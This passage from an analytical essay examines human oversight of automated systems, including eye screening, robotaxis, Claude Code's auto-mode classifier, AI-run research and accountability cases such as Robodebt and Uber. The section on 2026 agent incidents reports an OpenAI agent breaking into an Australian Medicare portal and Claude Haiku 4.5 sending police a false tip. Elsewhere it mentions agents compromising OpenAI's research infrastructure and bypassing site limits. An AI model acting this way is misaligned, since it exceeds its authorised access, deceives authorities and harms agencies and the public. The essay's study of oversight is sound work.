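| IDx-DR | A specialist examines the patient's eyes | Clinic staff photograph everyone, and a specialist sees about a quarter | Level, unless the photography or the disease rate changes |
| MASAI | Two radiologists read each mammogram | One reads most, two read the riskiest | Close to the limit of a 50% saving |
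| Utah renewals | A clinician approves each renewal | A doctor reviews each recommendation | Not yet falling |
| Waymo | A driver works for about 40 minutes a ride | Remote staff are on duty for under two minutes a ride | Falling, by the company's account |

In the medical systems, human time levels off well above zero. A better algorithm could cut IDx-DR's false alarms, but the 19 patients in 100 who have the disease would still need a specialist, and all 100 would still need somebody to take the photographs. In the Swedish trial, the minimum comes from a rule that a person reads every image. That minimum is less secure, because a health service can drop a rule far more easily than it can remove the need for photographs.

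In driving, the need for human help has not visibly levelled off yet. Waymo says improvements have "materially reduced" requests for help per mile, and it expects further reductions. At February's ratio of remote workers to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 workers on duty. If the same 70 workers handled that fleet, each would cover about 286 cars. A staffing figure for the larger fleet would therefore be good evidence on whether remote work is heading towards zero.

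Staffing may not fall as fast as requests for help do, because a company has to prepare for its busiest hour. A power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights could leave hundreds of cars needing help at once. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock is also costly, because it takes about 300 full-time employees.

The figure of two minutes a ride also leaves out most of the people who keep the service running. Waymo describes its remote staff as a small part of a workforce that includes mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards, and professional drivers who test the technology. Taxi drivers used to do some of this work themselves, such as cleaning and refuelling. The work grows with the number of cars and the distance they drive, however good the software is. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million driverless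 rides in California in September 2026, and the cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Each empty mile adds wear, charging and perhaps a remote request. Mindell's argument is strongest here, though these people maintain the fleet and don't make decisions about particular journeys.

### What the operators' figures leave out

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. That number matters for judging the human role, but Waymo called it a trade secret and said it wasn't material to judging the driving system. The staffing figure only sets an upper limit. If each request took ten seconds and the 70 workers were never idle, they could handle about ten requests per ride. The true number might be close to that, or it might be one request every 50 rides, and both would fit everything Waymo has published.

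Older evidence doesn't show how often Waymo's cars need human help now. An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements, in which the automated system hands over or a person takes over, in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may count different events, and the cars have changed a great deal since. In 2025 Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its remote assistance. The auditors confirmed that the work met the industry's definition of assistance rather than remote driving, but that definition depends on what staff do, not how often they do it.

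Crash rates can't fill the gap either, because they describe the whole service, including its remote staff, maintenance crews and the managers who choose which roads to serve. The car does all the emergency braking and steering, which probably account for most of the low injury rate. But nobody outside the company can tell how many rides would have ended badly or got stuck without a person's advice. IIHS warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a much larger fleet, and its researchers call their method of reading each crash report unsustainable as the number of cars grows (*Rise of the machines*).

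When no specialist reads patients' photographs, a clinic can also lose its way of measuring how often the system is wrong. Abràmoff and colleagues could count the 25 people IDx-DR missed in their trial only because experts in Wisconsin graded everybody's eyes. In an ordinary clinic, no one re-examines a patient whom the system has cleared, and a missed case may surface years later, if at all, as a loss of sight that nobody connects with the test. A clinic could check the system by sending a random sample of cleared patients' photographs to a specialist. At the trial's rates, about 3% of cleared patients would have the disease, so a sample of 1,000 would contain roughly 30 misses, enough to show whether the system was doing much worse than before.

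## AI agents in software, research and mathematics

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Unlike an eye-screening system or a driverless taxi, which performs one kind of task, an agent takes on whatever task its user describes, so the user can hand over more or less of the work from one hour to the next. The agent reads the request, takes an action such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next action, until it finishes or stops to ask a question. For example, a programmer might ask it in a single sentence to fix a shop's website that charges tax twice. The agent then searches the code, edits two files, runs the tests, and tries again if one fails.

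A programmer without an agent does all of this work. With an agent that asks permission for every action, the programmer approves each step, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. With an agent that doesn't ask, the programmer sets the goal and reviews the finished code.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them all off.

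An Anthropic study published in February 2026 shows how users' habits changed with experience. Blockchain News reports the following figures from the study. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action ran without approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

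People who trusted the agent more also interrupted it more. They had moved from in the loop, where users approve each step and can object at the prompt, to on the loop, where the prompts are off and users can object only by interrupting. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments, and people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have differed from the others all along. Anthropic's text, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, adds that some users may simply have been adjusting the default setting to suit themselves.

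Most agent turns were short enough for a person to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki. But the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and Bainbridge's evidence suggests that those who did would watch badly.

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced user approval with an automated check as the default safeguard in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a separate classifier that examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

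Anthropic's reason was that users approved 97% of the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove users were careless. The company therefore also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands. It reports the totals and the disagreements, which are enough to work out the whole table.

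| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, an improvement of about half a percentage point. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate, so the two tended to miss the same commands. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

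These testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer guarding an employer's database might check commands more carefully. Anthropic also benefits when customers leave its agent running. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Evidence from real use is weaker but also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode was no check at all, since a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission prompts switched off.

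People rejected 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task but only 3% of its individual actions. The theory of information overlap may explain the difference. Whether a command will delete a database is a technical question, and the classifier has nearly all the information the user has. But the quality of a plan depends on what the user wants, and the agent has only part of that information. Some users who rejected a plan were probably reconsidering a vague request rather than correcting an error, but they changed the outcome either way.

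### Where firms keep a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Administrators can add their own prohibitions or turn auto mode off for everyone.

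Some firms have used the same controls to remove prompts. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted it because tired engineers were starting to bypass the permission checks altogether. Requiring a person to approve every action can therefore lead to less checking than requiring approval only rarely.

Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro have moved human review to the end. Engineers there check finished code changes after agents have worked for hours, or overnight at Nuro. Anthropic's experiment tested people on single commands, so it doesn't show how well this works. A reviewer has more context and fewer interruptions, but must judge several hours of work at once. The experiments on checking AI output give little reason to assume that reviewers will notice errors.

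### Research at AI companies

AI companies are handing a growing share of their own research to agents and have begun to publish measurements. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next aim is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

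OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main estimates. In October, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated over that period, so part of the rise may come from choosing tasks better.

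An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks saves less than 46% of the work, because someone has to check every result to find out which ones are good. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 three-hour tasks, spends 20 minutes checking each result, and redoes every failure from scratch. Checking takes about 33 hours and redoing the 54 failures takes 162, so the researcher saves about 105 of the original 300 hours, or 35%.

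| Tasks done unaided | Hours checking | Hours redoing | Saving on the original 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 33 | 231 | 12% |
| 46% (October) | 33 | 162 | 35% |
| 100% | 33 | 0 | 89% |

Real researchers can often rescue a half-finished attempt, so these figures probably understate the saving. They also show why checking takes up a growing part of the job as agents fail less often. Checking would have been an eighth of this researcher's remaining work in March and a sixth in October. If agents never failed, checking would be the only work left, unless the researcher stopped doing it.

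Success rates also vary widely around this average. Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Monitoring a training run is much like the job of Bainbridge's plant operators, so agents are taking over work that people do poorly.

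OpenAI's September report also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This measure counts text, and a decision about what to study next can be one sentence long, so it doesn't measure how much the agents influenced such decisions. Attendance at office hours is easier to interpret. Several OpenAI teams used to hold them to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The experts who gave this help lost that role, while the researchers who had come to them with questions kept theirs.

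The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. Anthropic's measure weights tasks by how long they would take people, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Outsiders have examined Anthropic more closely than OpenAI. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment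 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Taken at face value, these numbers imply that Anthropic would work about 40% more slowly without AI's recent contribution. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. But this doesn't measure how much the people contribute. Measuring that would require taking the researchers away and seeing how far the agents got. Progress might stop altogether, even if the agents had been working most of the hours.

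### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics comes closer to such a test because a computer can check the result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

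Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach. He says he did so until Claude pulled far ahead of him near the end, in a remark quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert work with hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. For those results, the human role in finding the proof had shrunk to choosing and describing the problem.

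In an earlier attempt at the hypothesis, which Anthropic described in August, Claude found a related new result instead. It ran more copies of itself to look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it already. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist validate the work, and Alpöge and a colleague examined it. Nobody has reported whether Claude could have gone on to prove the hypothesis without Alpöge, so his contribution is hard to measure, like that of a correspondence chess player whose engine might have drawn the game alone.

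The proof has no ordinary written version. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years to read it. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that software checks every step of a formal proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Readers don't have to trust Claude or Alpöge, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks each step.

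The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the intended statement, and several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he had an AI agent run his own check. He published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the check, which reduces the risk of relying on the agent.

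None of these programs can tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The British mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version that looks right is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though a competent reader sees the mistake at once.

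Experts in Lean and number theory had already done this work for the Riemann hypothesis, when they vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Other results lack that vetting. Of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

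Confirming that the statement is right may not remain a human job either, because people can choose a question and still be unable to confirm that a machine has answered it. A recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

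Machine checking also leaves the proof unexplained. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians want to understand a proof partly so they can use its ideas elsewhere, and that work has hardly begun.

### Who chooses the goal

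In all three fields, people have kept choosing what to work on for longer than they have kept doing the work, as Licklider expected. One argument that they will keep choosing is that a goal, such as a lender's tolerance for risk, is not a prediction that a machine could get right. This fits current practice at OpenAI, where people set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to the company's September report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

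In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it also restricted work on its Astra model because of what the model might do in cyberattacks. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so people had curbed one project without slowing the overall work much.

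The opposing argument is that choosing a research goal is mostly a matter of prediction. Researchers who pick the next experiment are estimating which one will prove worthwhile, and the estimate can later be checked against the outcome. Agents can learn from the record of these estimates and outcomes as they learn from other results. In November, OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgement, and they credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In comments to the company, one researcher expressed "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

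Scientists outside the AI companies already share the work of choosing and refining research questions with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic researchers. The researchers often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. They sampled only people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so the study can't show how common this is among scientists in general.

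The second argument is stronger for research questions, and the first is stronger for the purposes that research serves. An agent may become better than people at judging which experiment will make a model faster or which lemma will lead to a theorem, and a person's opinion on those questions would then deserve less weight. Whether a company should build the faster model depends on whose interests count and how much risk they should bear. Greater accuracy doesn't entitle a machine to make that decision, though people could still choose to leave it to one. Human supervision in OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher is a condition the company chose.

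People could also end up choosing goals in name only. If an agent proposes ten projects, ranks them and writes the case for each, a research director who always takes the first has about as much influence as the Dutch grants officials had by the early 1980s. A laboratory could check for this by having its directors write down their own priorities before they see the agent's list.

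## Who was held responsible when automated decisions failed

A research director who approves whatever an agent proposes can at least be questioned if the project goes wrong. When a program decides a case alone, it can be harder to say who should be held responsible for a mistake. Philosophers have disagreed about this since 2004, and several public failures now allow a rough test of their answers.

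### Missing blame and misplaced blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias begins with the usual rule that a machine's maker or operator answers for what it does. The rule seems fair when they can predict the machine's behaviour. For example, an engineer who chose too thin a cable for a lift could have worked out that it would snap. Matthias argues that machines that learn are different, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what they will do, so it would be wrong to hold either morally responsible or liable. He thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. The encyclopedia article *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his argument as the claim that the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

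The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that responsibility requires prediction and control, and that nobody has enough of either. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the second assumption. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can't foresee everything it will do but still controls whether it inflicts harm, so Himmelreich thinks commanders can be responsible. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) questions the first assumption. People hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding reasons, criticising or claiming compensation, and these don't all require the same degree of control. Tigard considers the practice flexible enough to cover new technology.

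Himmelreich's reply is convincing when somebody knowingly releases a dangerous machine, but weaker when a company has taken every reasonable precaution and its machine still causes harm. Under Tigard's broader view, the victim could still demand an explanation or money from the company, though there might be nobody who deserves blame.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an automated system's failure can fall wrongly on the nearest human operator. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News coverage mostly blamed the operators, who had made the accident much worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and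 they were misled by the tank they relied on instead, which stayed full. Managers had also left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks.

Elish's claim is about public perceptions of fault, though she expects these to influence investigators and courts. She finds no moral crumple zone in the case of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians operating it couldn't see that anything was wrong, and the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame just after a highly publicised accident, especially if they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

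*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for people to remain in control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a bank wants to lend only to people who can afford to repay, its program should give a different answer when an applicant loses a job. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. A bank with an excellent program could still fail this condition if nobody there understood the program.

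Neither condition requires a person to handle each case, so a fully automated lender could satisfy both.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The program spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

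Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year would give A$1,000 a fortnight. She would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the agency would ask her to repay money she was entitled to.

Officers had previously checked such discrepancies, often by asking employers for pay records, and had sometimes used averaging as a last resort. They had started about 20,000 reviews a year, but by late 2016 the agency was starting about that many a week. Recipients now had to do the checking themselves, sometimes by finding payslips from years before. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

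In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, but the 2015 cabinet proposal mentioned neither averaging nor any need to change the law. The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

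Recipients and journalists were describing false debts by the end of 2016. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised detailed concerns with senior managers in early 2017, and that March a tribunal member found that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using averages until November 2019.

At taxpayers' expense, the government refunded the money it had collected from recipients, agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. In September 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had run the department responsible. Penalties for officials still in the service included reprimands, fines and demotions, but the inquiry couldn't punish those who had left. The national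 anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The company had stopped using two-person crews several months earlier.

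The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms. As Elish describes, Uber's software also disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

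An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds, or less than four metres, before the impact, so Vasquez could have prevented the crash only by watching the road herself. She had a television show playing on her phone and was looking down for much of the journey. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and had been reading work messages. The Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

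Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber "would likely not be at fault". A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

Of these cases, this one fits Elish's pattern most closely, and she had discussed it while the possible charges were still undecided. Vasquez was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road and a more attentive driver would probably have braked in time. But the blame was divided unfairly. Uber's managers put one person in a role that people are known to perform badly, supervising software that couldn't recognise a common hazard, and none of the managers was charged.

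*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which human oversight can fail. Some, such as fatigue and automation bias, concern the person. Others, such as too little time to react or a late notification, come from how an organisation sets up the work. The Tempe crash involved both kinds. In the criminal case, the court could consider whether Vasquez's phone use breached her duty, but it had no occasion to consider whether the late alarm breached Uber's.

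### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an order-routing program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, turned 212 customer orders into more than four million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. The program sent customers' trades to the stock exchanges without anyone supervising individual decisions. It made nearly 1,500 trades a second, far too many for anyone to check.

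The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, explained the failure in an October 2013 order. A technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the installation. On the eighth server, the new orders triggered an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. This function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

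Knight's staff had time to act before trading began. About an hour and a half before the market opened, the firm's systems began sending them automatic emails that mentioned the fault, 97 in all. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff saw that something was wrong but couldn't find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail too. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the trading in its first minutes, even if no one understood the fault.

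Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. Their shares fell by about three-quarters in two days, and the firm survived only because outside investors put in $400 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and charged no individual. Few people disputed who should bear the loss, since the program had mainly harmed the firm that ran it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved data that wasn't public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

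A month later Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it.

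No person approved either action. The companies discovered what had happened only when they reviewed their records, and both government bodies learned of it from the companies.

| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company had found the incident | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told the agency | 10 September | 7 October |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

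The total delays were similar, but OpenAI waited longer to report what it had found. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine to report it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach within 54 days but then waited at least 29 more. The Australian government was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, where its email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. The Philadelphia police called their own wait "unacceptable".

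The immediate consequences were changes to the companies' procedures. Anthropic said it was changing its training and had told the White House and every affected agency, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

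Australia's response could go further. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review but didn't publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider making companies report AI incidents within a fixed time. The review also raised the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually let prosecutors charge a company for inadequate precautions without showing that anyone there intended the harm. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

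Until such rules exist, outsiders depend heavily on what a company looks for and chooses to disclose. In another incident, OpenAI agents targeted a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour. That was a fair description, but OpenAI could still have told the people affected.

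### How well the theories fit

| Case | Who or what decided | Who could have intervened | Who noticed | Who paid | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A program that averaged incomes | Officials and ministers | Recipients, a compliance officer and a tribunal member | Recipients, then taxpayers | Reprimands, fines and demotions for some officials |
| Uber | Driving software | The safety driver, and Uber beforehand | The safety driver, too late | Herzberg with her life; Uber by private settlement | Probation for the safety driver |
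| Knight Capital | An order-routing program | Technical staff | Staff, who couldn't find the cause | Shareholders | A $12 million fine for the firm |
| Medicare portal | An OpenAI agent | OpenAI, before or during the run | OpenAI, weeks later | The agency, in staff time | None announced |
| Police tip | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic, before or during the run | Anthropic, ten weeks later | The police, in staff time | None announced |

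Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Robodebt or Knight Capital, because both systems followed fixed instructions and didn't learn. A competent person who examined those instructions could have predicted the result. Robodebt's victims waited years for an answer because officials ignored warnings, a familiar failure of government that could also have happened if clerks had calculated the debts by hand.

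The Uber car used learned software to recognise objects, but the Safety Board criticised choices people had made, such as the one-second delay and the missing provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The engineers could have predicted that somebody would cross a road outside a crosswalk, even though they couldn't have predicted Herzberg's death that evening.

The agents of 2026 come closest to what Matthias had in mind. Nobody at Anthropic wrote an instruction to deceive the police, and probably nobody foresaw it. However, the company decided to let a model act on random live websites, and its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. OpenAI decided to run an agent on the internet with fewer safeguards than its public models had. Himmelreich's point about commanders applies well to both companies, since they controlled whether their agents could cause this kind of harm. Matthias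 could fairly reply that almost any machine might do something harmful, and that a vague expectation of trouble isn't enough for blame. His argument will be stronger after an incident in which the company carefully restricted and monitored its agent and the harm was of a kind nobody had seen before.

Elish's theory explains the Uber case better than the others. Vasquez was the only person with a role in that case and the only individual convicted of a crime in any of the five. At Knight Capital, the SEC could have blamed the technician, but it blamed the firm's missing controls. The two AI companies had no operator to blame for the particular act. Their incidents also came to light slowly and with the source already known, as the Therac-25 accidents did. Removing the person from the loop may therefore make it easier to blame the organisation. Five cases can't establish this, and Vasquez may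 instead have been convicted because criminal law has long covered careless drivers who kill, while it offers much less guidance on harm from a bad averaging formula.

Blame can also fall on people outside the organisation, as it seems to have done in Robodebt. The scheme treated recipients as though they had misreported their incomes, and for years many had to prove that the program was wrong. Recipients were more directly affected by the decision than any official, and they had even less control over it than Vasquez had over the car.

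The standard of meaningful human control is more useful for locating each failure. All five systems failed the tracking condition. Robodebt's program didn't account for income in each fortnight, the fact that mattered most under the law. Knight's program kept buying and selling after it had filled customers' orders, against the interests of the people who ran it. Results on the tracing condition were less uniform. Government lawyers understood what was wrong with averaging, but the people with the power to stop it either didn't ask them or didn't act. At Knight, nobody seems to have understood that the old function could still run. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, but in large organisations different people often hold the knowledge and the authority.

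Adding more human steps wouldn't necessarily solve this. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish between people who can only stop a machine, people who make the final choice, and people whom the machine consults repeatedly as it works. They argue that repeated consultation makes the result easier to explain, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But it makes responsibility harder to assign, because the outcome depends on a long chain of human and machine contributions. An organisation that wants to be clear about who is responsible after a failure may do better to name one person in advance who understands the system, can halt it and will answer for it.

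### Errors that nobody hears about

Publicised failures are a biased sample of automated errors. These five became known because the harm was dramatic, the victims had their own evidence, or a company searched its records and reported what it found. Robodebt's recipients could check the agency's claims against their payslips, but a patient wrongly cleared by an eye-screening system has nothing similar to check. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of agent runs, according to Information Age. Most organisations that use automated systems do no comparable search. Small errors with no visible victim are probably the most common kind, and nobody may ever be held responsible for them.

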